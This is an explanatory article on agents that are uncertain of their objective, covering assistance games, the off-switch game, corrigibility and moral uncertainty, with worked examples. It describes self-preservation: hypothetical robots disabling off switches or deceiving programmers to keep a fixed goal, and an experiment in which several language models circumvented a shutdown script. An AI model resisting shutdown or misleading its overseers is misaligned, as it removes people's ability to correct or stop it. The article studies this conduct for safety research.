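# Uncertainty about the objective as a source of an AI agent's incentives

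## What it means for an agent to be unsure of its objective

In artificial intelligence, an agent is any system that perceives its surroundings and acts on them, and its objective is whatever it acts to bring about. Designers normally fix the objective in advance. Since about 2011, researchers have also studied agents that start out unsure of their objective and have to work it out, mostly from what people say and do. They hope such an agent will ask before it acts and let people stop it, even though it isn't rewarded for doing either.

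*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth 2025) uses an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019), in which a software assistant, Rob, must decide whether to book Alice into an expensive hotel. Rob does not know how Alice feels about expensive hotels. If doing nothing counts as 0, the booking could be worth anything from −40 to 60 to her, and Rob treats every value in that range as equally likely, so the average is 10. The designer of a second assistant has simply told it that a booking is worth 10 points. If the only choices are to book or not to book, both assistants book. They differ once Alice can answer a question. Rob has a higher expected payoff from asking than from booking outright, because her answer gives it information about its objective. For the second assistant, a booking is still worth 10 points after Alice says no, so she becomes an obstacle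 to earning them.

### Utility, probability and evidence

The numbers in the example are utilities. A utility function gives every possible outcome a number, higher for better outcomes. A reward function does the same job in instalments: it gives a number at each step, depending on the situation and the action, and the agent tries to collect the largest total over time, often counting later rewards for a little less. Because an agent rarely knows how things will turn out, it weighs outcomes by their chances. The expected utility of an action *a* is the sum, over every way *w* the world might be, of the probability of *w* times the utility of doing *a* in it:

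EU(*a*) = Σ *p*(*w*) · *u*(*a*, *w*)

An action with an even chance of yielding a utility of 20 or 0 has an expected utility of 10. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell traces the rule of maximising expected utility back to Antoine Arnauld, who proposed in 1662 that people should maximise expected value. Daniel Bernoulli replaced money with utility in 1738, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the rule an axiomatic basis in 1944. Russell calls the usual way of building AI on this foundation the "standard model", in which people define the objective and the machine pursues it.

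An agent that is unsure of the objective needs probabilities for the objective too. Each candidate objective is a hypothesis, and the agent's prior is the set of probabilities it gives the hypotheses before it sees any evidence. Bayesian updating revises these by multiplying each hypothesis's probability by how likely the evidence would be if that hypothesis were true, then rescaling the results so that they add up to one. Suppose Rob gives a probability of 0.6 to "Alice cares most about comfort" and 0.4 to "Alice cares most about price", and then sees her choose the cheapest flight. If a price-minded traveller would do that nine times in ten and a comfort-minded one three times in ten, the products are 0.36 for price and 0.18 for comfort. After rescaling, the probability that Alice cares most about price is about 0.67, up from 0.4.

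### Three kinds of uncertainty

Objective uncertainty here means a probability distribution over what the true objective is, where the true objective is what the agent is meant to bring about. It is easily confused with uncertainty about the facts. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, describe a customer-service decision in which a buyer reports a faulty product and wants a refund. An AI agent making the decision may not know whether the product is faulty or whether the buyer is honest. This is uncertainty about the world, which belongs in the *p* of the formula. The agent may also not know how the retailer weighs lost money against a breach of its own returns policy. Inspecting the product will not settle that, because it concerns *u*. According to Russell, AI researchers stopped assuming definite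 knowledge of the world in the 1980s but largely failed to notice that they should also stop assuming definite knowledge of the objective.

Mathematically, uncertainty about the objective is not sharply distinct from uncertainty about ordinary facts, because a modeller can treat the true objective as one more hidden fact, as the formal models below do. It differs from other hidden facts because it determines what counts as success and the agent learns about it mainly by watching a person. Uncertainty about ordinary facts gives people a separate reason to keep control. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) points out that an agent that knew a person's utility function exactly could still lack information that the person has, and so choose a course that the person knows to be disastrous.

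A designer can doubt an objective without the agent being unsure of it. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) discusses a textbook example of a vacuum robot that earns reward for cleaning up dirt. The robot's best strategy is to dump the dirt out and clean it up again, repeatedly. The designer may have had doubts about that reward from the start, but the robot has none because the reward is simply what it maximises.

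Making the robot cleverer does not help. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) considers an agent that maximises a utility function U and then learns that its programmers meant it to maximise a different one, U\*. The agent now knows what its programmers intended, but its objective is still U, and a future in which it pursues U\* is poor as judged by U. So the agent has a reason to prevent the change, and possibly to mislead the people who want to make it.

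A designer can make an agent uncertain about its objective and still leave it certain of a mistaken higher-level goal. In another example from Soares and colleagues, an agent must maximise the internal satisfaction of all humans but is unsure what satisfies them. It would investigate whether opiates or stimulants work better. It would also resist attempts to turn it off and stop it drugging people, because it has no doubt that internal satisfaction is the right target. They concluded that uncertainty about the utility function was unlikely to be enough. They acknowledge that the example is crude, but it raises the serious worry that every agent of this kind takes something as given, even if only the rule by which it learns the rest.

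### Why a fixed goal is a reason to stay switched on

Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, imagines a chess robot whose utility function rewards winning games. An unplugged robot wins no games, so a robot that chooses by expected utility has a reason to prevent the unplugging, even if nobody built in a fear of death. Russell makes the same point with a robot that can't fetch coffee if it has been switched off. This incentive weakens the reassurance roboticists tend to give nervous onlookers, that they can always unplug such a machine.

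The arithmetic is short. Suppose the agent expects utility *V* if it keeps running and *V*₀ if somebody switches it off, and puts the chance of a switch-off at *p*. Leaving the switch alone has an expected utility of (1 − *p*)*V* + *pV*₀. Disabling the switch, at a cost *c*, brings *V* − *c*. Disabling wins whenever

*p*(*V* − *V*₀) > *c*.

Suppose a coffee robot assigns a value of 1 to delivering a cup and 0 to not delivering it. It is sure to deliver the cup if it stays on, but it sees a one-in-ten chance that somebody will switch it off. Leaving the switch alone therefore has an expected value of 0.9, so the robot does better to disable the switch if doing so loses less than 0.1 in value, whatever the person's reasons for switching it off.

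Capability matters because it determines which options the agent has and how hard they are to carry out. Soares and colleagues observe that programmers can easily make a simple system stop at the press of a button. It is harder to stop an agent that can consider disabling the shutdown code, talking its programmers out of pressing the button, or building a successor without a button. The same reasoning applies to changes to the agent's goal. Omohundro's robot would resist a programmer who wanted it to play checkers as well, because it would then play less chess.

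Turner and colleagues formalised the argument. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) explains their version using an agent that can move to a room on the right, a room on the left, or a shutdown state. An agent that enters the shutdown state can never leave it, so policies that maximise average reward tend to avoid it. Turner and colleagues also suggest that such an agent would go on to accumulate resources, but they give little argument for this.

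How much of this applies to real systems is disputed. The inequality depends on *V* being larger than *V*₀, and an agent that expected to do better switched off would have the opposite incentive. The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved a similar result: under six assumptions about an agent's preferences and planning, it will reliably try to prevent its shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers what follows when the button stays unpressed, and try to cause the press if it prefers what follows a press. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, discusses Thornley's theorem and raises a more basic objection. An agent may have many goals, including respect for people's wishes, and survival can serve one goal while damaging another, so we can't infer what the agent will do until its goals and their relative importance are specified. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, considered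 an agent with randomly selected desires and found that rational choice is then biased towards options that leave less to chance and towards keeping the desires it has, though such a bias is much weaker than a drive.

Experiments with language models have not settled the matter either. Thorstad reviews one by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave thirteen models a series of mathematics problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would run a shutdown script. Three models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, since superseded, circumvented the shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. When the user's prompt told them to comply, the rate fell to 2% in o3 and to zero in GPT-5, but only to 72% in Grok 4. A team at Google DeepMind then eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by explaining that complying meant continuing to request problems. That looks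 more like confusion over conflicting instructions than like the chess robot's behaviour. The self-preservation argument is best read as a conditional. An agent has a reason to resist shutdown if it has a fixed goal, expects to serve that goal better by running, and has an easy way to keep running, but other reasons may outweigh it.

Researchers would prefer an agent to be corrigible, meaning that it accepts correction, modification and shutdown without resisting or provoking them. The original definition by Soares and colleagues has four parts. A corrigible agent tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It does not manipulate or deceive them. It tends to repair safety measures that break, or at least reports the breakage. It also preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it changes itself or builds other agents. An agent that stops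 on command but lies about its plans is therefore not corrigible. Thorstad leaves out the ban on provoking a shutdown, arguing that an agent whose own actions would lead to catastrophe might do well to encourage people to stop it.

### Where the idea came from

Daniel Dewey proposed agents that are uncertain about their objective in *Learning What to Value* (2011). Dewey objected to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to maximise a reward signal, because the signal can diverge from what people value. LessWrong's *Value learning* describes the alternative, in which the designer supplies a pool of possible utility functions and a rule that assigns each one a probability based on everything the agent has observed so far. The agent then maximises average utility over the pool, weighted by probability.

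Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014) arrived at a similar structure in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*. They wanted computer assistants that save people effort, and were not concerned with shutdown. They had published a first version in 2007, with help for people with dementia among its intended uses. In their "hidden-goal" model, a person picks a goal from a finite set, such as a dish to cook or a folder to find. The assistant sees the state of the world and everything the person does, but never the goal. It starts from a probability distribution over goals, takes turns with the person, may choose to do nothing, and is scored by the person's own standard of success. In two game-like tasks and a folder-navigation task, the assistants substantially reduced the work people had to do.

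Fern and colleagues modelled the person as part of the assistant's environment, following a fixed rule of behaviour. In their 2016 paper on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead modelled the person as a player in a game with the robot. They saw two flaws in using ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour assumed to be optimal or close to it, to align a machine with a person. The first is that a robot that copies a coffee drinker's reward function will try to get coffee for itself. This is easy to fix by making the robot's objective the person's reward, whatever that turns out to be. The second is that efficient behaviour is a poor way to teach. Someone who makes a quick cup while the robot watches never shows it where the spare coffee is, or what to do when the pot is left on the hotplate.

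Russell, a co-author of the CIRL paper, condensed the approach into three principles: the machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as fully as possible, it is initially uncertain what those preferences are, and human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them. Earlier conference slides, published by the Future of Life Institute (2017), used "human values" where *Human Compatible* has "preferences", and "best" source where it has "ultimate". Only the second principle involves uncertainty, so an agent built this way does not doubt that it should serve human preferences or that behaviour reveals them.

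### The parts of an assistance game

An assistance game, originally called a CIRL game, is a game between a person and an agent who share a reward function that only the person knows. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the definition with a game in which a person wants some mixture of paperclips and staples, and a robot does not know which mixture. The person first makes two items in total, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

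| Part of the game | What it is | In the office-supplies game |
|---|---|---|
| States | The situations that can arise | How many paperclips and staples the person owns, and which round it is |
| Two sets of actions | What each player can do | The person's three ways to make two items; the robot's three production runs |
| Transition rule | The probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions | New items join the stock and the round number goes up by one |
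| Reward parameters, θ | The possible true objectives | A number from 0 to 1, the weight on paperclips as against staples |
| Reward function | The score both players receive, which depends on θ | θ × paperclips made + (1 − θ) × staples made |
| Prior | The probability of each starting state and each θ | How likely each weighting is before anyone acts |
| Discount factor | How much later rewards count against earlier ones | How much the robot's round counts against the person's |

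At the start of the game, θ and the initial state are drawn from the prior. Both players know the prior, but only the person sees θ. At each step, both players observe the state, choose their actions, see what the other did, and receive the same reward. The robot's strategy may depend on past states and actions but not on past rewards, because seeing the rewards would often reveal θ. So in the office-supplies game, the robot's only evidence about the person's taste is which two items the person made. A pair of strategies is optimal if it yields the highest expected sum of discounted rewards.

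In this basic version, θ is constant and the person knows it perfectly. Russell lists extensions to people who choose imperfectly, people who do not know their own preferences, and groups. The definition includes no separate reward for the robot's learning or the person's teaching. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues remark that the robot still has a reason to learn and the person to teach, because they share a reward function that only the person knows.

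## Uncertainty that cannot be resolved

In an assistance game, the agent can learn about the objective from a person. If an agent can learn nothing more about the objective, its uncertainty does not affect how it maximises expected utility. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call it well known that such an agent can replace its distribution over reward functions with the average reward function and behave exactly as before.

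### Why the average is enough

The result concerns Markov decision processes (MDPs), the standard model of an agent that acts repeatedly. An MDP is roughly an assistance game with the person taken out. It keeps the states, the agent's actions, the transition rule, the starting probabilities and the discount factor, written γ, and it has a single reward function *R*. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on anything earlier. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. Its value is the discounted reward it collects on average over all the histories *h* that could unfold, where a history is a sequence of states *s*₀, *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on:

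*J*(π) = Σ *P*(*h* | π) · [*R*(*s*₀) + γ*R*(*s*₁) + γ²*R*(*s*₂) + …]

Suppose the agent gives probability *p*₁ to reward function *R*₁, *p*₂ to *R*₂, and so on, and will never receive evidence about which is right.

1. The agent's expected value for a policy is *p*₁*J*₁(π) + *p*₂*J*₂(π) + …, where *J*₁ is the policy's value if *R*₁ is the true reward function.
2. The probability of a history depends on the policy and on how the world works. It does not depend on which reward function is true, because the agent sees nothing that would lead it to act differently in the two cases. Every *J* therefore uses the same weights *P*(*h* | π), and the agent can average over reward functions inside each history instead of outside.
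3. Within a history the rewards are simply added up. Averaging the totals gives the same answer as averaging the reward in each state and then adding. The average reward in state *s* is *R̄*(*s*) = *p*₁*R*₁(*s*) + *p*₂*R*₂(*s*) + …
4. The expected value of the policy is therefore its value under *R̄* alone. This holds for every policy, so the agent ranks all of them just as an agent certain of *R̄* would.

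Ramachandran and Amir's *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007) gives a version of this result for MDPs small enough to write out as a table. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) extends it to infinite sets of states and reward functions, where changing the order of averaging in step 2 also requires total reward to be bounded. The paper applies the result to an agent that watches a person before acting. The system learns to predict the average reward given what the person did, without having to represent the distribution of possible rewards.

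Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* applies the same reasoning to uncertainty that no possible observation could remove, and concludes that the agent ends up acting on one constant utility function. It then has the same incentives as any agent with a fixed goal. For example, if the coffee robot thinks a delivered cup is equally likely to be worth 2 or 0, the expected value is 1. The robot therefore has exactly as much reason to disable its off switch as the robot that was certain of 1, provided it does not treat being switched off as evidence about what coffee is worth.

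### Painting a room

Suppose a robot has to paint a room for its owner and thinks the owner is equally likely to prefer red or blue. In either case, the owner would mildly like grey.

| Colour | Pro-red hypothesis | Pro-blue hypothesis | Average | Average after multiplying pro-red by ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 10 | −10 | 0 | 45 |
| Blue | −10 | 10 | 0 | −45 |
| Grey | 2 | 2 | 2 | 11 |

The robot picks grey, which is not the best colour under either hypothesis, so a robot that acted only on the hypothesis it found likelier would never choose it. Uncertainty can moderate an agent in this way. Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, see this as an advantage because it can curb the extreme behaviour that comes from commitment to a single ethical theory. But a designer could get the same grey room by writing 0, 0 and 2 as a fixed reward.

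In the last column the pro-red scores are ten times larger, at 100, −100 and 20. The ranking of the colours on that hypothesis and the proportions between the gaps are unchanged, and the probabilities are still one half each. But red now wins easily, and it overtakes grey at any factor above 1.5.

### Comparing scales

*Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) explains that preferences satisfying the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms determine a utility function only up to a choice of unit and zero point, much as a temperature can be given in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Moving the zero point is harmless here, because it raises or lowers every option by the same amount. But changing the unit for one hypothesis affects the choices of a robot that averages over two, even though a robot certain of the pro-red hypothesis would act the same whether red scored 10 or 100.

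Multiplying a hypothesis's scores by ten affects the choice in the same way as multiplying its odds by ten. The robot with the enlarged scores behaves as if it had kept the original scores and given the pro-red hypothesis a probability of 10/11. A designer who sets the prior carefully but ignores the units therefore hasn't chosen the prior that the robot in effect acts on.

Sometimes the hypotheses can be put on a common scale. If they all concern one person's taste in paint, the designer might measure each in what the person would pay for the colour. The office-supplies game sets its scale by convention, with weights on paperclips and staples that always add up to 1. A common scale is harder to find when the hypotheses disagree about what matters at all. Philosophers study that case as moral uncertainty, where a person is unsure which ethical theory is correct. MacAskill and colleagues defend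 the same averaging rule as the default, applied to how strongly each theory favours each option.

MacAskill and colleagues show that saving a life can't serve as a shared unit for utilitarianism and prioritarianism, because the exchange rate depends on whose life the theorist picks. Utilitarianism adds up wellbeing, while prioritarianism gives more weight to gains for people who are worse off, for instance by adding up the square roots of wellbeing. Both theories count saving two similar people as twice as good as saving one. But suppose wellbeing is measured in years lived, and a drug gives someone nine more years. For a sixteen-year-old, utilitarianism counts a gain of 25 − 16 = 9 and prioritarianism a gain of 5 − 4 = 1, so treating the two gains as equal makes one prioritarian unit worth nine utilitarian ones. For a sixty-four-year-old, the prioritarian gain is only about 0.5, which makes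 the same unit worth more than sixteen.

### When one hypothesis outweighs the rest

Large stakes can make up for a tiny probability. If the pro-red scores are a thousand times their original size, the robot paints the room red even when it gives the pro-red hypothesis a probability of only 0.2%. The average score is then about 10 for red, 6 for grey and −10 for blue.

When the stakes are infinite, no probability above zero is small enough to ignore. MacAskill and colleagues describe Doug, who can save ten lives by telling a lie. Doug is 99% sure of utilitarianism, which puts the lie 9.99 units ahead of honesty, and gives 1% to an absolutist view on which lying is never permissible. If the absolutist view treats lying as infinitely bad, the lie has an expected value of minus infinity. But Doug should presumably also give some small probability to a view on which letting the ten people die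 is infinitely bad, and then averaging across the views can no longer rank the options.

MacAskill and colleagues mainly reply that uncertainty about facts raises the same problem, since a person should not be completely certain that no infinitely good heaven exists. They add that an absolutist theory may only rank options, with no measure of how much worse one is than another. They admit that nobody has a fully satisfactory solution. The problem's generality doesn't help someone building an agent. An agent with a wide range of hypotheses will probably have some with very high stakes, and those may not be the ones its designer thought hardest about.

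### Attempts at a fair scale

The obvious fix is to rescale every hypothesis so that its best option scores 1 and its worst scores 0. The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed something close to this for moral theories. MacAskill and colleagues object that it favours theories that sort all options into just two categories. For example, an absolutist might regard all lies as about equally and maximally wrong, while a utilitarian's scale might run from forcing 10 billion people into lives of agony to saving 10 billion lives. Giving the two scales the same range makes one lie to a murderer at the door as bad as the 10 billion lives of agony. Someone who gave the absolutist view a probability of only 0.000001% would still have to tell the murderer the truth.

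MacAskill and colleagues prefer to give every theory's scores the same variance, a measure of how widely the scores spread around their mean. For each theory, they subtract the mean score and divide by the standard deviation, the square root of the variance. They argue that a theory that gives every option the same score has no influence on the choice, and that another theory's distance from this flat theory is a fair measure of its influence. That distance is the standard deviation. They recommend the method only for theories that have no common scale, because otherwise it would erase real differences in how much is at stake. In the paint example, the method cancels the factor of ten, and the robot goes back to grey.

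Awkwardly, under this method, adding an option that the agent never chooses can change its choice among the others. Ecoffet and Lehman found this in a simulated trolley problem, where their agent could divert a runaway trolley so that it hit one person instead of several. They then added a "doomsday" option that was by far the worst on both of the agent's ethical theories. The agent never chose it, but in many cases switched from diverting the trolley to doing nothing. The same thing happens if the paint robot can also demolish the room, at −300 on the original pro-red scale and −12 on the pro-blue one. The standard deviations are then about 130 and 9, so dividing by them shrinks the pro-red preferences among colours far more than the pro-blue ones, and the robot paints the room blue. MacAskill and colleagues accept this sensitivity, though not confidently. The alternative is to measure the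 variance over every conceivable option, and they doubt anyone could do that in practice.

Other proposals avoid common units by modelling the decision as a parliament. In 2009 Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord suggested giving each theory delegates in proportion to its probability and imagining that the delegates bargain and then vote. *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty* calls the model under-specified. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, supply a definite rule, proportional chances voting, in which an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. They also show that existing approaches to moral uncertainty correspond to parliaments with different rules and procedures. The parliament is therefore a useful framework, but its recommendations depend mostly on which procedure is chosen.

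Ecoffet and Lehman's experiments show how much the procedure can matter. In one of their schemes, each theory gets the same number of votes, which are weighted by the theory's probability. In a version of the trolley problem with a middle option, the agent practically never took that option, even when the two theories were almost equally likely. Each theory did best by putting all its votes on its favourite option, so the more probable theory won. A paint robot run this way would never choose grey. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, in *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, use bargaining without voting. In an earlier version of the paper, they found bargaining somewhat less prone to domination by improbable high-stakes theories, but tentatively judged averaging better. The published version leaves open whether bargaining is better than averaging on a scale like the variance one.

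### Where the averaging argument fails

The four-step argument assumes that the agent scores each policy by its average. A risk-averse agent also cares how badly a policy does if an unfavourable hypothesis is true. With the enlarged pro-red scores, red is worth 100 or −10 and grey is worth 20 or 2. A robot that considers only the worst case picks grey, while one certain that red is worth 45 and grey 11 picks red. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) applies a less extreme form of this risk aversion to agents whose distribution over rewards comes from demonstrations, people's preferences or a designer's imperfect reward.

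Ambiguity aversion, a reluctance to rely on probabilities that aren't known precisely, has a similar effect. Suppose the robot can only narrow the probability of the pro-red hypothesis to between 5% and 50%, and it judges each colour by its lowest average over that range. Red then scores −4.5, blue −45 and grey 2.9, so the robot picks grey again.

The averages also require an exchange rate between hypotheses, and an agent may not have one. It could then prefer one option to another only if the first came out ahead at every exchange rate. The paint robot would have no preference between red, blue and grey, since each wins at some rate, though it would still prefer grey to a drabber colour worth 1 on both hypotheses. Its preferences are incomplete, whereas an agent certain of a reward function can always rank two options or judge them equal. Even a small doubt can leave many options unranked.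 MacAskill and colleagues consider someone who is 99.99% sure of utilitarianism and gives the remaining 0.01% to a view on which one person's wellbeing can't be compared with another's. If every exchange rate counts, that person can no longer rank saving a hundred lives above preventing a stranger's headache.

The argument fails at step 2 if the agent can get evidence about the true objective before it acts. The agent will then act differently depending on which reward function is true, so the histories no longer have the same probabilities in each case. If the owner will truthfully name a colour when asked, the paint robot expects 10 from asking first and 2 from painting the room grey straight away, so it does better to ask, as Rob did with the hotel.

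## Why an uncertain agent would let a person stop it

Rob gets information by asking Alice about the hotel. If Rob also promises to follow her answer, she can stop the booking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues built the off-switch game to find out when an agent would willingly let a person stop it. In the game, an agent can act, switch itself off, or defer, which means proposing an action and letting a person approve or stop it.

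### The moves and the payoffs

The game has two players, a person and a robot, who are considering one possible action, such as booking the hotel. The action is worth *U* to the person, where *U* is positive if the action would leave her better off and negative if it would leave her worse off. She knows *U*, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot's goal is to do as well as possible by her standards. It moves first and has three options.

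- It can act at once and bypass her oversight, for instance by disabling the off switch.
- It can switch itself off, which counts as 0.
- It can defer. It tells her what it would like to do and waits, and she either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

| Robot's move | Payoff if the person would switch it off | Payoff if the person would let it go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | *U* | *U* |
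| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Defer | 0 | *U* |

The payoffs include no reward for obedience and no penalty for disabling the switch. Waiting costs nothing either.

This is an assistance game reduced to a single decision. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) treats the random draw of *U* as an opening move by Nature, a standard device in game theory called the Harsanyi transformation. The robot and the human share an objective, but only the human knows the value of *U*.

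Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their model to the prisoner's dilemma, a simple game that represents many more complicated situations. They expect their model's main lesson to carry over to cases with many people and machines, repeated interactions, deception or physical force, but they did not prove that it does.

### The gain from deferring

Let π(*U*) be the probability that the person lets the action go ahead when it is worth *U* to her. Deferring then pays *U* with probability π(*U*) and otherwise pays 0. The robot's incentive to defer, written Δ, is the expected value of deferring minus that of the better alternative:

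Δ = E[π(*U*) · *U*] − max{E[*U*], 0}

Here E is the average over the robot's beliefs. A rational person allows the action when *U* is at least 0 and stops it when *U* is negative, so her π is always 1 or 0.

Neth calculates the gain for Rob, who thinks the hotel booking's value to Alice is equally likely to be anywhere from −40 to 60, with an average of 10. If Rob defers, there is a 60% chance that Alice approves, and the bookings she approves are worth 30 on average. Deferring is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 0 = 18, which is 8 more than booking outright. This gain equals the expected loss that her veto prevents, since there is a 40% chance that she would dislike the hotel, and those bookings would be worth −20 on average (0.4 × 20 = 8).

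Theorem 1 of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues generalises the example. If the person is rational, Δ is never negative, so the robot never does worse by deferring. If the robot also assigns some probability to *U* being positive and some to *U* being negative, Δ is positive, so deferring is better than any alternative.

1. Deferring and acting at once give the same result when *U* is zero or more, because the person lets the action go ahead. When *U* is negative, acting brings a loss and deferring brings 0. The advantage of deferring is therefore the probability that *U* is negative times the average size of the loss in those cases. This can't be less than zero.
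2. Deferring and switching off give the same result when *U* is negative. When *U* is positive, deferring brings *U* and switching off brings 0, so the advantage of deferring is the probability that *U* is positive times the average gain in those cases. This can't be less than zero either.
3. Δ measures deferring against the better alternative, so it equals the smaller of the two advantages. It is therefore never negative.
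4. Suppose the robot thinks *U* might be negative. Then there must be some definite loss that it gives some definite probability of exceeding, and the advantage over acting is at least the product of the two. The same goes for gains and the advantage over switching off. If *U* could have either sign, both advantages are above zero, and so is the smaller one.

For Rob, the advantage of deferring is 8 over booking and 18 over doing nothing, so Δ is 8.

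The comparison with switching off matters because an agent that shut down at every doubt would be safe but useless. Benavoli and colleagues require that an agent neither block its shutdown mechanism nor force the mechanism to activate, and that it keep working when nobody wants it to stop. In the off-switch game, a robot that satisfies the theorem's conditions has no reason to block a shutdown or force one.

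The theorem applies to confident robots too. Neth changes the range to run from −10 to 90, so that Rob is 90% sure Alice would like the hotel. Booking outright is now worth 40, and deferring is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, only 0.5 more. That is enough for Rob to defer, because the game has no penalty for waiting. If the annoyance or delay of interrupting Alice reduced the payoff by more than 0.5, Rob would book without asking, even though she is perfectly rational and Rob assigns a 10% chance to her disliking the hotel.

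### A person's veto and a lightning strike

The coffee robot compared *p*(*V* − *V*₀), the value it expected to lose from a switch-off, with the value it would lose by disabling the switch. That calculation uses the same *V*, the value of running, whether or not anyone reaches for the switch. This works if the robot might be shut down by lightning, because lightning is no more likely to strike when the coffee is unwanted.

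Suppose there is a 40% chance that lightning will shut Rob down if it waits, and no chance if it books at once. Waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, compared with 10 for booking at once. If Alice controls the off switch instead, the chance of a shutdown is still 40%, but waiting is worth 18 because she stops only bad bookings, while lightning is equally likely to stop good ones.

Waiting can't be better than both acting and switching off if shutdowns are random. If the chance of a shutdown is *q* whatever the value of *U*, waiting is worth (1 − *q*) × E[*U*]. This lies between 0, the value of switching off, and E[*U*], the value of acting, so waiting can at most tie with the better of the two, and only when *q* is 0 or 1 or when E[*U*] is 0. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the earlier model by Soares and colleagues essentially treats the person at the button as random in this way,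 so its robot can at best be indifferent between its options.

The coffee robot's inequality still applies to Rob if *V* is the value of carrying on when Alice wants it to stop. In those cases the booking is worth −20 on average, so *p*(*V* − *V*₀) is 0.4 × (−20 − 0) = −8. Disabling the switch would leave Rob 8 worse off in expectation, even if it took no effort.

To have a reason to let a person stop it, the robot must be unsure about *U* and must also treat the person's decision as evidence about *U*. An uncertain robot that regarded Alice's veto as an accident, unrelated to whether she likes the hotel, would want to bypass her just as it would want to avoid the lightning.

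### An agent that is already certain

If the robot is certain of *U*, it can't learn anything from the person's decision. By Corollary 1, deferring is then a best move only if the person is rational. Suppose the robot is sure that the booking is worth 10 to Alice. A rational Alice will approve, so the robot gets 10 whether it defers or acts. If she would mistakenly refuse one time in twenty, deferring is worth 9.5, and the robot does better to book at once.

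In general, a robot that is certain of a positive *U* has Δ = −*U*(1 − π), the expected loss from a mistaken refusal. For a negative *U* it has Δ = *U*π, the expected loss from a mistaken approval. Neither can be above zero. (The published formula has these two cases the wrong way round, which would give a certain robot a positive reason to defer.)

The tie with a perfectly rational person offers little protection, because any practical advantage in disabling the switch would break it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues don't find the corollary surprising, since a robot that knows exactly what the person wants, and is as capable as she is, ought to prevent her mistakes. That is reassuring only if the robot's certainty is justified. A wrongly certain robot will make the same calculation and count it as a mistake every time the person correctly refuses.

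Rob's rival gets 10 points for a booking whatever Alice thinks of it, so it treats a refusal from her no differently from the lightning. If it expects her to refuse 40% of the time, waiting for her answer is worth only 6 points to it, compared with 10 for booking without waiting.

### How the incentive grows with uncertainty

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues plotted Δ for a robot whose beliefs about *U* follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. If the mean is μ and the standard deviation is σ, and the person is rational, the incentive is

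Δ = σφ(μ/σ) − |μ|Φ(−|μ|/σ),

where φ gives the height of the standard bell curve and Φ the area under it to the left of a point. With a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, this is 0.242 − 0.159, or about 0.08. With a standard deviation of 3, it is 3 × 0.377 − 0.369, or about 0.76.

| Mean of the robot's beliefs | Δ at standard deviation 1 | Δ at standard deviation 2 | Δ at standard deviation 3 |
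|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 1.20 |
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 0.0004 | 0.06 | 0.25 |

The gain from deferring grows as the robot's beliefs spread out, because harm becomes both more likely and more severe. With a mean of 1, the robot sees a 16% chance of doing harm when the standard deviation is 1, and a 37% chance when it is 3. The harm it expects in those cases also grows, from about 0.5 to about 2.1. Moving the mean away from zero reduces the gain. A mean of −1 gives the same figures as a mean of 1, because the robot's best alternative is then to switch itself off, and deferring lets the person approve an action that the robot would have abandoned.

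The figure of 0.0004 is positive, as Theorem 1 requires, but it is too small for an engineer to want to rely on. The theorem proves only that the incentive exists, and the strength of that incentive depends on how uncertain the robot still is.

These calculations simply assume that the robot is uncertain. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) objects that the original game does not really capture Russell's three principles, because the robot never learns the person's preferences. It proves earlier off-switch results again for robots whose uncertainty comes from machine-learning models that learn preferences.

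### Good's theorem on free information

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe their reasoning as exactly analogous to a theorem about the value of information, which is how much better an agent expects to do by learning something before it chooses. The best-known proof is in a three-page note that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967. Torsell (2024) explains in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* that Good was answering a puzzle set by the philosopher A. J. Ayer. Someone betting on a horse may know that the champion jockey will ride it, along with many other relevant facts. The horse has one probability of winning given the jockey alone and another given everything the bettor knows. Ayer asked why the second is a better guide if both are correct for the evidence they use.

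Good's answer is that an agent expects to do better with more evidence. Suppose an agent can choose now or first make an observation that does not itself lower its utility. The expected utility of observing first is at least as high as that of choosing now, and it is higher unless one option would be best whatever the agent observed.

The table below shows the proof. Each entry is the probability of Alice's answer times the average payoff of Rob's option when she gives that answer.

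| Rob's option | If Alice would say yes | If Alice would say no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book | 0.6 × 30 = 18 | 0.4 × (−20) = −8 | 10 |
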